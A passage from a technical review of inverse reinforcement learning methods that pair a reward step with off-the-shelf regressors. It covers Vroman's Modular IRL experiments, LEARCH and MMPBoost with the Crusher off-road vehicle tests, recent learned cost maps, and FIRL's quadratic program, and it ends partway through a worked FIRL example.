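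A neural network assumes the least about the reward's shape. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a large enough two-layer network can represent any binary function. But training adjusts the weights by local search, which in general isn't guaranteed to find a good fit. There are exceptions, and *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) analyses convergence for a reward in the form of a two-layer network, a structure theorists favour because it behaves almost linearly near its starting weights. The analysis concerns gradient updates to the weights, so it doesn't cover Modular IRL, which fits a network to new labels at every iteration.

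### A grid with one feature per block

Vroman first tested whether separating the reward step from the fitting step hurts performance when the reward is linear. An agent moved around an 8×8 grid divided into 16 square blocks, with one feature per block. Each move succeeded 70% of the time and otherwise took the agent in one of the other directions. Vroman gave each block a reward of zero with probability 90% and a random value between 0 and 1 otherwise, and discarded reward functions with fewer than two nonzero blocks. She ran each algorithm for 1,000 iterations with K = 15, α = 0.1, β = 2 and γ = 0.9, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Given enough demonstrations, Modular IRL performed optimally with either linear regression or a tree, as did MLIRL.

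The experiment can't show any advantage of one hypothesis class over another. Each state belongs to exactly one block, so any function of the features amounts to a list of 16 rewards, one per block. Both a weighted sum and a tree with 16 leaves can represent every such list. The experiment does show that the loop of gradient steps and refits works, even with the tree's safeguards against overfitting.

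Modular IRL with linear regression took 120 seconds, while MLIRL took 40. Vroman also found the modular Gaussian process much slower than its integrated counterpart, and considers this unsurprising because Modular IRL makes external calls to Weka. The reward step may contribute as much to the slowness, since it takes four times as many multiplications as MLIRL's update, by the count given earlier.

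### Learning the AND reward

The second experiment uses the AND environment, where the agent earns a reward only in a state that is both red and striped. The agent has to go down from the starting state S0 to reach it. Vroman trained the learners on 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 demonstrations that began in random states.

Modular IRL with linear regression gave both features a weight of 0, so it chose at random in S0 and scored the same as a random agent. MLIRL did worse. Vroman reports that it always took a wrong action in S0 and earned a little reward only because some runs started on the way to the goal. This is odd because MLIRL maximises likelihood, and with plenty of data the most likely linear reward gives the down action a probability close to 25%, the same as random choice. MLIRL should therefore have at least matched the random agent. Its steps may have been too large, since the gradient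 grows with the number of demonstrations, but Vroman doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

The tree learned to act optimally even from a few demonstrations. The neural network and the Gaussian process also succeeded. So did Gaussian process IRL (GPIRL), an existing method by Levine, Popović and Koltun that learns the rewards and the Gaussian process together.

The first gradient shows why the tree and the linear regression part ways. Suppose that the expert goes down once, all rewards start at zero, β = 2 and γ = 0.9. Leaving out the slips, the gradient is 4.98 for the first plain state on the downward route, 4.48 for the second and 4.04 for the goal. It is negative for every state on the other three routes. The next table averages the gradient over states with the same features and compares it with a least-squares fit. (These figures are a calculation for illustration and assume that S0 is plain.)

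| Features | Number of states | Average gradient | Least-squares fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| Red only | 2 | −2.25 | −0.08 |
| Striped only | 2 | −2.25 | −0.08 |
| Both | 1 | 4.04 | −0.30 |

Before the fit, both plain states on the downward route rank above the goal because they are nearer to S0. Fitting a tree that groups states by their features puts the goal first, which is the correction the fitting step is supposed to make. The plain states on the left route, which the expert avoided, have the same features as those on the downward route, so they fall in the same group and pull its average down to 0.99.

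The linear fit explains only 0.2% of the variation in the gradient, and it ranks the goal last. It gives each feature a weight of −0.21, small enough that a regression routine might discard both weights as noise, which would account for the zero weights in Vroman's experiment. She describes the same effect, in which the large increases for plain states mislead the linear learner into treating those states as desirable and red states as something to avoid.

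The tree that Vroman's algorithm learned also gives plain states a relatively high reward, though they are worth nothing to the expert. She explains that the agent passes through plain states on its way to the goal, so the gradient pushes their reward up. The table also shows plain states with rewards well above those of states with one feature.

The error in the learned tree must come from limited data, an unfinished search or the tree's settings. Only one function of the two features, up to a constant, exactly reproduces the expert's choice probabilities in S0, and it gives plain states the same reward as states that are only red or only striped. (This calculation isn't in the thesis either.) The error didn't affect the score, because the agent still went down.

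### Settings that the thesis leaves out

Vroman names the Weka classes she used but gives few of their settings, even though some determine whether a regressor can succeed. Her tree learner requires at least two training examples in every leaf by default, according to its documentation, Weka's *REPTree*. The AND environment has a single goal state, so under this setting no leaf could contain the goal alone. Vroman presumably changed the setting, since her tree gives the highest reward to states that are both red and striped.

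It is also unclear which kernel Vroman used for the Gaussian process. Weka's *Class GaussianProcesses*, which documents the current version, lists a polynomial kernel of degree 1 as the default. This kernel produces only linear functions of the features, so it could not have solved the AND environment. Either Vroman chose another kernel or her version of Weka had a different default.

The class doesn't tune its kernel to the data, and neither did the older version that Pentaho's *GaussianProcesses* describes. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose the kernel and the noise level by hand. The noise level controls how closely the fit follows the labels. If the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, a single isolated label moves the prediction only halfway from the average to the label.

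### A reward that depends on the agent and a block

In the third experiment, which produced the thesis's most surprising result, an agent moves around a 4×3 grid with three rooms and can push a block, as in the puzzle game Sokoban. Each combination of agent and block positions is a state. There are six yes-or-no features, three for the agent's room and three for the block's. The expert earns a reward when either the agent is in the red room or the block is in the blue room, but not both. This condition is an exclusive or (XOR).

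Vroman gave the learners between 1 and 3,125 demonstrations and averaged the results over 100 runs. Modular IRL reached optimal performance with both the neural network and the Gaussian process. GPIRL never did better than a random agent, and Vroman doesn't explain why.

The XOR reward fits badly with the idea that similar states have similar rewards. The features distinguish only nine situations, one for each pairing of the agent's room with the block's room. Of the 18 pairs of situations that differ only in the agent's room or only in the block's room, 12 have different rewards. A Gaussian process that predicts the reward of an unseen situation from that situation's nearest neighbours will therefore often be wrong.

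Wulfmeier and colleagues found that GPIRL performed poorly for this reason in a test they named Binaryworld. Every cell of a map is red or blue, and a cell's features are the colours of the nine cells in its 3×3 neighbourhood. The reward is positive if exactly four are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise, so changing one colour can turn the best reward into the worst. GPIRL recovered rewards for some of the colour patterns it had encountered, but its estimates for new patterns were inaccurate and too smooth.

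This explanation is incomplete for the XOR environment, though. In Binaryworld, which has 512 possible patterns, GPIRL needed more demonstrations than the network did. In the XOR environment, it made no progress even with 3,125 demonstrations of only nine situations, while Vroman's modular learner solved the task also using a Gaussian process. In Modular IRL, the regression receives a label for every state at every iteration, so it never has to predict the reward of an unseen situation. GPIRL's failure could also have come from a poor starting point for its search or an unsuitable kernel, and the published details aren't enough to separate these causes.

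Jin and colleagues address the similarity problem by stacking Gaussian processes. The first layer transforms the features and the second predicts rewards from them, so states with similar original features can end up far apart. They report better results than earlier methods on a benchmark they also call binary world, so GPIRL's failure is weak evidence against Gaussian processes in general.

Vroman reports no results for a tree or a linear learner in the XOR environment. A tree should be able to find a useful first split. If the nine situations are equally common, testing whether the agent is in the red room removes 10% of the variance in the true reward, whereas in the balanced case above it removes none. A linear learner might also do reasonably well, because a reward that favours the red room for the agent and penalises the blue room for the block would lead the agent to a rewarded situation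 whenever the block starts outside the blue room and out of the agent's way. Without a linear baseline, it is hard to tell how much the environment requires a nonlinear reward.

### Overfitting in new environments

Vroman noticed no overfitting or underfitting when she tested learned rewards in the environment that had produced the demonstrations, so she designed the fourth experiment to bring both out. It uses 3×3 grids with three features. One marks the goal, a single random cell, and the other two are distractions, each present in about half the cells. The true reward is the goal feature alone. Each training example is a new random grid with one demonstration, and the learner has to find a single reward function for all the grids. Vroman then tested this function on 10 more random grids.

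She compared four regressions:

- a constant reward;
- a weighted sum of the three features;
- a weighted sum of products of two features;
- a weighted sum of products of three features.

Each learner ran for 5,000 iterations with K = 6, α = 0.1 and β = 3. The constant learner failed because a reward that is the same everywhere gives the agent no reason to go to the goal. The linear learner reached optimal performance with 5 training examples. Vroman writes that the quadratic and cubic learners needed more, at least 25, but the training sizes she lists stop at 20, so one of these numbers must be wrong or incomplete.

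The linear and cubic learners generalize differently from one grid to the next. In each grid, the goal cell can have either, both or neither of two distractions, which makes four possible combinations. A linear learner uses the same goal weight for all four. A cubic learner can give each combination its own reward, so if it has only seen goals without distractions, its data don't determine the reward of a goal with both. With n training grids, the expected number of combinations that never appear at a goal is about 4 × 0.75ⁿ, which is 0.95 for 5 grids and 0.01 for 20.

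The original environment doesn't reveal this weakness. If a combination of features doesn't occur there, its reward has no effect on the agent's behaviour, so the learner isn't penalised for getting it wrong. The same is true of the AND and XOR experiments, where Vroman trained and tested in a single environment. Those results show that a regressor can represent and learn the reward, but not how it would treat combinations that were absent from the training environment.

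Wulfmeier and colleagues tested transfer on larger maps, using a version of the Objectworld benchmark with 1,024 cells and randomly placed coloured objects. Only some of the colours affect the reward. They trained a neural network and GPIRL on one map and evaluated them on others. GPIRL learned a good reward from few demonstrations, and the network caught up as the number of demonstrations grew. Both handled irrelevant colours well, though the network overfitted slightly more when there were more of them. These results agree with Vroman's finding that a more flexible reward function needs more data, but Wulfmeier and colleagues compared two whole algorithms, so the regressors may not be the only cause of the difference.

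### How far the evidence goes

The four experiments support the fairly narrow claim that one reward step works with several kinds of regression and that a nonlinear regressor can learn rewards that a linear one cannot. All the environments are tiny, with 64, 10, at most 132 and 9 states, and Vroman designed the last three to make a particular point. Tests this small are unlikely to reveal problems with local maxima or long computing times, though they make the stalled refits described earlier more likely. Nobody appears to have published a replication, and the missing settings would make an exact one difficult.

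*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) still uses the idea of plugging in standard regressors. It recovers rewards with off-the-shelf methods and gives guarantees that don't depend on a particular network architecture. Of the works discussed here, only Vroman's thesis compares a tree, a network and a Gaussian process on the same demonstrations and with the same reward step.

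### Reward trees learned from preferences

Researchers have since used trees for a related problem, learning rewards from people's preferences, in which a person compares two recordings of an agent's behaviour and the learner looks for a reward that agrees with the choices. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned trees from both human and synthetic comparisons. They chose trees mainly because a person can read them and check what the agent is trying to achieve. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts their method among those that make the task itself readable. Each internal node of the tree tests a state and action, and each leaf gives a reward.

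The readability of trees would matter little if they performed much worse than networks. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) compares the two while keeping the rest of the algorithm as similar as possible. On high-dimensional tasks, trees are broadly competitive with a network that has three layers of 256 units. This is a larger test of trees as reward functions than any of Vroman's. The result only partly carries over to IRL, because the paper's method learns from comparisons between two recordings, which give it different information from demonstrations.

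More recently, Li (2025) trained decision trees to predict which of two responses a language model would prefer, using human ratings of each response on five attributes. The trees show which attributes predict the model's choices. They depend on people having rated useful attributes beforehand, just as Vroman's trees depend on being given features such as red and striped.

Some designers prefer to keep the reward linear and put the nonlinearity into the features. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defends this choice because linear rewards are easier to interpret and compute with. Its method also needs linear rewards, because each preference rules out part of the space of possible weights, and the geometry that makes this efficient works only in the linear case. The argument is strongest when a designer can name the relevant feature combinations in advance, which the learner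 in the AND environment cannot rely on.

Newer techniques also avoid the problem that an ordinary tree's choice of tests has no derivative. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) trains differentiable trees directly on preferences, without hand-made features, and finds that they can often learn interpretable rewards in visual control tasks. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains ordinary axis-aligned trees by gradient descent and uses them as policies. A reward tree of this kind could in principle follow the likelihood gradient directly, without a regression step.

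## LEARCH: fitting the correction and adding it to the reward

Modular IRL refits its whole reward function in every iteration, whereas an older family of methods from Carnegie Mellon University fits only a correction and adds it to the function learned so far. Its developers wanted to teach path planners which terrain to prefer, so the methods learn costs (negative rewards), and the planner looks for the path with the lowest total cost. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006) introduced MMPBoost, the first of these methods to learn nonlinear costs. *Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009) replaced it with a simpler algorithm, LEARCH.

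A typical problem is a map divided into cells, with a demonstration that runs from a start to a goal. The learner only compares the expert's path with the best path under the current costs, without modeling how often the expert makes mistakes. A planner such as A\* can find the best path quickly. These methods can treat the planner as a black box, whereas Vroman's reward step has to differentiate through value iteration.

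### Maximum margin planning

Both algorithms extend a linear method by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*. It looks for costs that make the expert's path cheaper than any other. To rule out trivial solutions such as zero cost everywhere, it also requires a margin, which is larger for paths that differ more from the expert's. Let ξᵢ be the expert's path on map i, Cᵢ(ξ) the total cost of a path ξ, and Lᵢ(ξ) its loss, for example the number of cells on ξ that the expert's path doesn't visit. The condition is

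Cᵢ(ξᵢ) ≤ Cᵢ(ξ) − Lᵢ(ξ) for every path ξ.

The number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the map, but the learner only has to check the path with the lowest right-hand side. To find it, the learner subtracts each cell's loss from its cost and runs the planner on the result. This lowers the cost of wrong paths during training, and the expert's path must still have the lowest cost.

Human demonstrations rarely satisfy every condition, so the method minimises the average violation over N examples plus a penalty on the weights w of the linear cost:

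R = (1/N) Σᵢ [Cᵢ(ξᵢ) − min_ξ (Cᵢ(ξ) − Lᵢ(ξ))] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The bracket is never negative, because the expert's path is one of the candidates and has no loss. It is also at least as large as the loss of the path the planner would choose without the handicap, since that path's cost is no higher than the expert's. Reducing the brackets therefore reduces an upper bound on how much the planner's path differs from the expert's. Without the penalty, a learner that had made the expert's path even slightly lower in cost than the rest could reach any margin by multiplying all costs by a large number.

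For linear costs, R is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. R has kinks where two paths tie, so the learner follows a subgradient, which generalises the gradient to such points. Ratliff and colleagues show that the learner converges to the minimum with step sizes proportional to 1/t, where t is the iteration number. A small constant step size gets near the minimum faster but may not get any closer.

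MMPBoost removes the restriction to linear costs by adding features. In each round, it fits a linear cost, plans with the handicap, and trains a classifier to separate the cells on the planned path from those on the expert's. The classifier's output on every cell becomes a new feature for the next linear fit. This is a form of boosting, which builds a complicated function from many simple ones, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

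### One round of LEARCH

LEARCH dispenses with the linear fit inside each round. It stores the logarithm of the cost as a function s of the features, which starts at zero, and repeats five steps:

1. Compute the cost of each cell, c = exp(s).
2. On each map, subtract the loss and find the cheapest path.
3. Label the features of each cell on the planned path +1 and those of each cell on the expert's path −1, and weight each label by the number of visits.
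4. Train a regressor or classifier h on the labels from all the maps.
5. Add the result to the log cost: s ← s + αh.

Steps 1 to 3 are the reward step, and the last two are the fitting step. The exponential keeps the costs positive, which A\* and many other planners need. The user still has to choose losses small enough that subtracting them doesn't make a cost negative.

The following grid is an illustration and doesn't come from the paper. An agent can move up, down, left or right between cells of grass and road.

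| Start | Grass | Grass | Grass | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Road | Road | Road | Road |

The expert goes down to the road, follows it and comes back up to the goal, crossing five road cells. The direct path crosses three grass cells. The loss is 1 for each grass cell. We ignore the start and goal because they are on every path.

At first every cell costs 1. The direct path across the grass costs 3, or 0 after subtracting the loss, and the road costs 5, so the planner chooses the grass. This gives three grass examples labelled +1 and five road examples labelled −1, which a tree with a single test fits exactly. With α = 0.25, the log cost becomes 0.25 for grass and −0.25 for road, and exponentiating gives costs of 1.28 and 0.78. The table shows the updates until they stop.

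| After round | Grass cell | Road cell | Direct path | Direct path minus loss | Road path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 3.85 | 0.85 | 3.89 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 4.95 | 1.95 | 3.03 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 0.47 | 6.35 | 3.35 | 2.36 |

After two rounds, the planner would already take the road without the handicap. Training continues for another round because the direct path's cost has to exceed the road's by a margin of 3. From then on, the planned path is the expert's path, so each road cell receives one label of +1 and one of −1, the fitted correction is zero, and the costs stay the same.

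In Modular IRL every state contributes a training example, but here the examples come only from cells on the two paths. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out the same limitation in MMPBoost. If the map also contained water that neither path crossed, the regressor would have no example showing that the cost of water should stay the same. A tree might put water in the same leaf as road and lower water's cost. Later rounds would correct this only if the cost fell far enough for the planner to choose a path across water.

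### The functional gradient

The labels come from differentiating the objective with respect to the cost function itself. Suppose that the cost of one particular feature vector x rises by a small amount. The cost of the expert's path then rises by that amount for every visit to a cell with those features, and so does the cost of the planned path. Leaving out the penalty on weights, the derivative of the objective is

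∂R/∂c(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ [nᵢ(x) − nᵢ\*(x)],

where nᵢ(x) counts the expert's visits to cells with features x on map i, and nᵢ\*(x) counts the visits on the planned path. The collection of these derivatives for all x is the functional gradient. The objective falls fastest in the opposite direction, which lowers the cost where the expert goes more often and raises it where the planner does.

This gradient is zero for every feature vector that appears on neither path, so following it exactly wouldn't generalise to a new map. LEARCH instead looks for a function h in the regressor's hypothesis class that agrees with the negative gradient. If example k has features xₖ, label yₖ and weight aₖ, a natural measure of agreement is Σ aₖyₖh(xₖ), which is large when h is positive on the planned path and negative on the expert's.

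Weighted least squares maximises nearly the same quantity. Because each label is +1 or −1, expanding the square shows that minimising Σ aₖ(yₖ − h(xₖ))² amounts to maximising

Σ aₖyₖh(xₖ) − ½ Σ aₖh(xₖ)².

The second term penalises large corrections. For a classifier that can only output +1 or −1, this term is constant, so the two criteria agree exactly. An ordinary regression routine can therefore find the direction. Ratliff, Bagnell and Srinivasa describe this step in *Imitation Learning for Locomotion and Manipulation* (2007) as projecting the gradient onto a simpler function that generalises.

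### Exponentiated updates

Adding αh to the log cost multiplies the cost by exp(αh), so the same correction changes a high cost by more than a low one. Theorem 3.1 of the LEARCH paper establishes that this still moves the cost in a useful direction. Let f be the current cost function, g the functional gradient and λ > 0 now the step size. The update changes the cost by

v(x) = f(x)(exp(−λg(x)) − 1),

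and the theorem states that −∫ g(x)v(x) dx > 0 unless the gradient is zero. In other words, the update has a positive inner product with the negative gradient. The proof rests on signs. Where g is positive, the exponential is below 1 and the cost falls. Where g is negative, the cost rises. Either way the product of g and v is negative.

At a kink, a step against a subgradient can raise the objective, however small the step. Ratliff and colleagues' conclusion that a small enough step always lowers the objective therefore needs some qualification. *Maximum Margin Planning* itself notes that the subgradient method often increases the objective from one iteration to the next.

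The theorem also assumes that the learner can represent the functional gradient exactly, which a regressor generally can't. Suppose the expert's path crosses two cells that cost 10 each, the planned path crosses three that cost 0.1 each, and a small tree happens to put all five cells in one leaf. The average label is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, so all five costs rise by the same percentage. The difference in cost between the paths was 19.7, and it grows. Adding the same correction directly to the costs would have narrowed the difference, because the planned path has more cells. (This example isn't in the paper, which leaves open when the approximate updates work well.)

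### What a linear regressor does

If h is linear, the log cost is a sum of linear functions, so it is linear too. The cost is then exp(w·x), and the effects of the features multiply. If steepness and mud each double the cost of a cell, a steep, muddy cell has four times the cost of a flat, dry one.

Theorem 4.1 gives the resulting update of the weights. Let η be the step size and g now be the ordinary gradient for a linear cost, which is the total of the features along the expert's path minus the total along the planned path. The update is

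w ← w − ηC⁻¹g, where C = Σ x xᵀ over all visits on both paths.

C is a covariance matrix of the features, except that it doesn't subtract their means. In the grid, with one indicator feature for grass and one for road, the first gradient is (−3, 5) and C has 3 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of C gives (−1, 1), so the log cost rises by η for grass and falls by η for road, as it did with the tree.

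Because of the inverse, the costs don't depend on the units of the features. If the grass indicator were 10 instead of 1, its gradient would be −30 and its entry in C would be 300. The weight would change by a tenth as much, but it would multiply a feature ten times as large, so the costs would be the same. Without the inverse, a margin method tends to favour features with large numerical ranges, because a small weight on them has a big effect.

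The exponential alone can represent the expert's choice in Vroman's AND environment, which no linear reward can do. Suppose being red multiplies a state's cost by 0.2 and being striped multiplies it by 4. A plain state then costs 1 and a red striped one costs 0.8. With γ = 0.9 and no slips, the discounted cost is 8.5 for down, 9 for left, 18 for right and 19.8 for up, so the agent goes down. (These weights are for comparison, and LEARCH wouldn't necessarily find them.) But states that are only red have the lowest cost, even though they are worth nothing to the expert, and the agent would seek them out in a different environment.

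### Choosing a regressor and stopping early

Ratliff and colleagues recommend trying several regressors and comparing the planned paths with demonstrations not used in training. They say that linear regressors tend to generalise well, and that with them the final cost function takes no longer to compute after 100 rounds than after one, which matters on a moving robot. With trees or neural networks, the robot would have to evaluate every function that LEARCH had added.

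Their compromise is to use linear regressors until progress stops, then train one nonlinear regressor. Its output becomes an extra feature, and further linear rounds can adjust how much that feature contributes. This returns to the central idea of MMPBoost but uses it sparingly, so the user controls how much nonlinearity enters the cost.

LEARCH also drops the penalty on large weights. Ratliff and colleagues instead limit the cost function's complexity by stopping early, since each round makes it more complex. A heavily regularised regressor also slows this growth. Stopping early limits the range of costs too. If h always lies between −1 and 1 and α = 0.25, the highest cost after T rounds is at most exp(0.5T) times the lowest. That is a factor of 4.5 after three rounds, which the grid example reaches, and 148 after ten.

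### Satellite images

The first tests of MMPBoost used paths that people drew on overhead images. The features of each cell were its brightness in a greyscale image, five blurred versions of that brightness and a constant. On a held-out region, the best linear cost was almost uniform, so the planner went nearly straight to the goal. MMPBoost, using regression trees with 10 leaves, matched the human paths well. The first feature it learned was largely a road detector. Ratliff and colleagues report that MMPBoost also outperformed a linear learner with extra features hand-designed for these images.

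A similar test compared linear planning with log-linear LEARCH, which uses a linear regressor and applies an exponential. LEARCH generalised to the held-out region within 6 iterations, while the linear planner again ignored the terrain. Within 20 iterations, LEARCH also converged to a much better objective value than the linear method reached in 300.

The 300 iterations are partly due to a different optimisation method. A second comparison, with colour, texture and multispectral features, is more informative because both learners used functional gradients and linear regressors. LEARCH still had a clearly lower loss on held-out paths. Ratliff and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of costs that an exponential can produce. A planner takes a detour only if the cost of the direct terrain is high enough. In the grid, for example, grass has to cost more than 5/3 as much as road.

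### Driving, footsteps and grasps

MMPBoost also learned from 301 short stretches in which an experienced operator drove a large robot through rough terrain by remote control. It used classification trees with 8 leaves and started from the features of the robot's existing, hand-tuned system. After a few rounds, its planned paths were closer to the operator's than the existing system's were. The comparison appears to use the same 301 examples that trained it, so it is weak evidence of how MMPBoost would perform on new terrain.

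Another application taught a fast planner to imitate a slow one. Choosing every footstep of a walking robot takes a long search, which an estimate of the remaining cost can guide. MMPBoost learned this estimate from the slow planner's routes. On 90 held-out problems for a two-legged robot, the search examined on average 123 times fewer nodes than with straight-line distance as the estimate, and 20 times fewer than with a hand-designed one. In the commonly used setting that trades some path quality for speed, the factors were about 11 for both, and for a four-legged robot they were only 2.2 and 3.5.

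LEARCH learned to place the feet of LittleDog, a small four-legged robot. For each step it chose among 961 locations, using features of the terrain and the robot's resulting stance. The regressors were neural networks with 15 hidden units. The learned cost reproduced the operator's preference for cracks that gave a stable foothold on rocky ground, and the limits of the robot's reach on flat ground.

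In the grasping study, the learner chose among 2,496 hand configurations for a three-fingered robotic hand. Ratliff and colleagues trained it on 22 of 23 simulated demonstrations and tested whether it could predict the remaining one. Many predictions looked sensible, but one was a grasp that would only suit a perfectly rigid object, because no feature described which parts were fragile or flexible. Neither study reports a success rate. They show that the method can work with small neural networks and few examples, but the evidence is mostly pictures. Both studies also involve a single decision in which every option can be listed, so they don't test planning over long paths.

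### The Crusher field tests

The largest study used Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle. Before a test, engineers converted satellite images and other overhead data into a map of costs, which the vehicle combined with its own sensor data. Designing and checking the cost function by hand usually took several days per site. With LEARCH, a person instead drew example paths on the overhead image. By drawing different paths over the same area, they could train the planner to take the shortest route, stay on roads or keep close to trees.

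People often draw a path longer than necessary through uniform terrain. If a drawn path crosses 12 grass cells and the shortest path crosses 10, the same features receive 12 labels of −1 and 10 of +1, so every round lowers the cost of grass. Ratliff and colleagues rescaled the visit counts to give the two paths equal weight, which improved performance on held-out paths.

The other difficulty was small errors in drawing, such as a line too close to an obstacle. The remedy was to replace the drawn path with the lowest-cost path inside a corridor around it. This also helped, as long as the corridor wasn't too wide, but it made the objective non-convex.

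The study compared linear regressors, neural networks, regression trees, and linear rounds with a few trees added as features. This last compromise performed best overall. Purely nonlinear regressors often fitted the training paths better but did worse on held-out ones. The loss ranges from 0, when the planned path follows the drawn one, to 1, when it is far away. For an area of about 60 km², the average loss on held-out paths was 0.551 with a LEARCH map and 0.675 with a hand-designed one, so paths planned with the learned map still differed considerably from the drawn ones.

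LEARCH became the default way to produce these maps in 2007 and 2008, and Crusher drove more than 600 km with them in official tests. At two sites, it drove the same course with different maps. The costs in the next table come from the vehicle's onboard perception system and estimate the risk along the route.

| Test and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
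| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1, hand-designed | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2, hand-designed | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove 2% to 3% further but incurred 23% less cost in the first test and 15% less in the second. The perception system is a reasonable way to compare the maps because engineers developed it separately and it used much more detailed data. But the table has only one result per map and course, so it doesn't show how much repeated runs would vary.

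### Learned cost maps in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still learn cost maps for off-road robots. *Trailblazer* (2025), which learns such maps for long-range planning, cites *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning*, the Crusher team's earlier account of this work. The closest recent descendant of LEARCH is the system in *TravSUITE* (2026), whose training Triest, Shaban and colleagues describe as a "LEARCH-like procedure". The system plans a path under the current costs and subtracts the visits on that path from the expert's. It uses the difference as a gradient for the weights of a single neural network, instead of fitting a separate regression and adding the result to a growing sum of functions. Its objective is based on maximum entropy rather than a margin.

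*TravSUITE* learned from about four hours of expert driving. Its network also predicts the parts of the terrain map that the sensors can't yet detect, which reduced the average distance between planned and expert paths at the main test site from 1.77 to 1.39. In these tests, the learned cost had only a small advantage over a hand-designed cost formula with tuned coefficients, applied to a similarly completed map. The formula scored 1.46 at the main site, and both scored about 1.40 at a second site.

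The trials on a real vehicle were also close. On a 1.4 km snowy course, the vehicle needed one human intervention and had no collisions when it used a cautious version of the learned cost. With the hand-designed formula, it also needed one intervention, because of a collision, but it drove faster, averaging 5.23 m/s against 4.49. This is too little data to rank the two methods.

Other recent systems learn traversability (how easily a vehicle can cross a piece of ground) from measurements instead of inferring costs from an expert's choices. Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments*, obtain labels from a vehicle's own experience of the terrain, then fit a Gaussian process that predicts those labels from satellite-image features. This is ordinary regression, with no reward step. They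 plan many routes on the completed map and use these routes as training data, partly because a human driver at a fork demonstrates only one of two good routes. *DGT-Map* (2026) learns costs that reflect how much the terrain disturbs the vehicle and that vary with location, direction of travel and type of vehicle.

Human routes remain useful as data. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) combines 1,130 km of recorded GPS tracks with terrain measurements such as slope and height. On a real robot, its planner produced routes within 5.5% of the distance of human ones. Crusher's planner could learn a preference for staying near trees from a few drawn paths, but that preference can't be inferred from measurements of rough ground.

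## FIRL: a quadratic program, then a regression tree

Modular IRL and LEARCH both improve the reward in small steps. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) introduced FIRL, short for feature construction for inverse reinforcement learning. Its reward step instead solves for a complete reward table that explains the demonstrations, and its fitting step then grows a regression tree on that table.

The user supplies a large collection of component features, which are yes-or-no properties of a state such as "the car is in the right lane". Many of them may be irrelevant. FIRL combines the relevant ones into new features, which it returns along with the reward. Levine and colleagues point out that the reward then carries over to any new environment where the component features are meaningful.

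### The quadratic program

At the start of a round, the current features divide the states into groups, and they can express any reward table that gives all the states in a group the same value. In the reward step of *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the new table must be consistent with the demonstrations and should depart as little as possible from what the current features can express. Let r̄(s) be the average reward of the group that contains s. For rewards that depend only on the state, the program chooses r(s) and V(s) for every state to

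minimise Σₛ (r(s) − r̄(s))²

subject to three sets of constraints:

- V(s) = r(s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) if the expert took action a in state s;
- V(s) ≥ r(s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) + ε for every other action a in that state;
- V(s) ≥ r(s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) for every action a in a state that the expert didn't visit.

Together, the constraints make the expert's action better than every alternative by at least a positive margin ε. Without this margin, a constant reward would satisfy every constraint with no departure. The size of ε only sets the units, because multiplying ε by 10 multiplies the whole solution by 10.

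The objective is a sum of squares and the constraints are linear in r and V, so the problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve. The reward step needs neither a step size nor derivatives of value iteration, both of which Modular IRL requires.

The true value of an unvisited state equals the return of its best action, but that constraint isn't linear, so the program only requires V to be at least that large. This is harmless if actions are deterministic and the demonstrations never leave the visited states. V is then correct along the expert's route, and inflated values elsewhere only make the alternatives look better than they are. But if the expert's own action can lead to an unvisited state, an inflated value there can make that action look better too. The program may then accept a reward that doesn't explain the expert's choice.

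### Growing the tree

The fitting step uses one training example per state, as in Modular IRL. It grows a regression tree that splits on the component features, then keeps the smallest tree that still represents the table well enough. The leaves of this tree become the groups for the next round.

Leaves can split or merge from one round to the next. If the new table gives different rewards to states in the same group, the new tree can add a test that separates them. If two groups now have similar rewards, the tree can drop the test that kept them apart.

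Each leaf represents a logical conjunction because a state reaches it only if every test on its path has a particular result. For example, states that pass the tests "red" and "striped" reach the leaf for "red and striped", while states that pass "red" but fail "striped" reach the leaf for "red and not striped".

Once the program finds a table with zero departure, nothing is left to improve, because the current features can express a reward under which every demonstrated action is optimal.

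### Red, striped and one unvisited state

In an illustrative example that isn't from the paper, an agent chooses between four exits, one for each combination of the properties red and striped, and the expert takes the exit with both. A fifth state elsewhere on the map is also red and striped, but the expert never had a chance to go there. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.9, the reward of the expert's exit must exceed each other exit's reward by at least 1. All five states begin in a single group. The starting state's reward doesn't affect the choice, so the example leaves it out.

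| State | First table | Average of its leaf | Second table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Striped exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red striped exit | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
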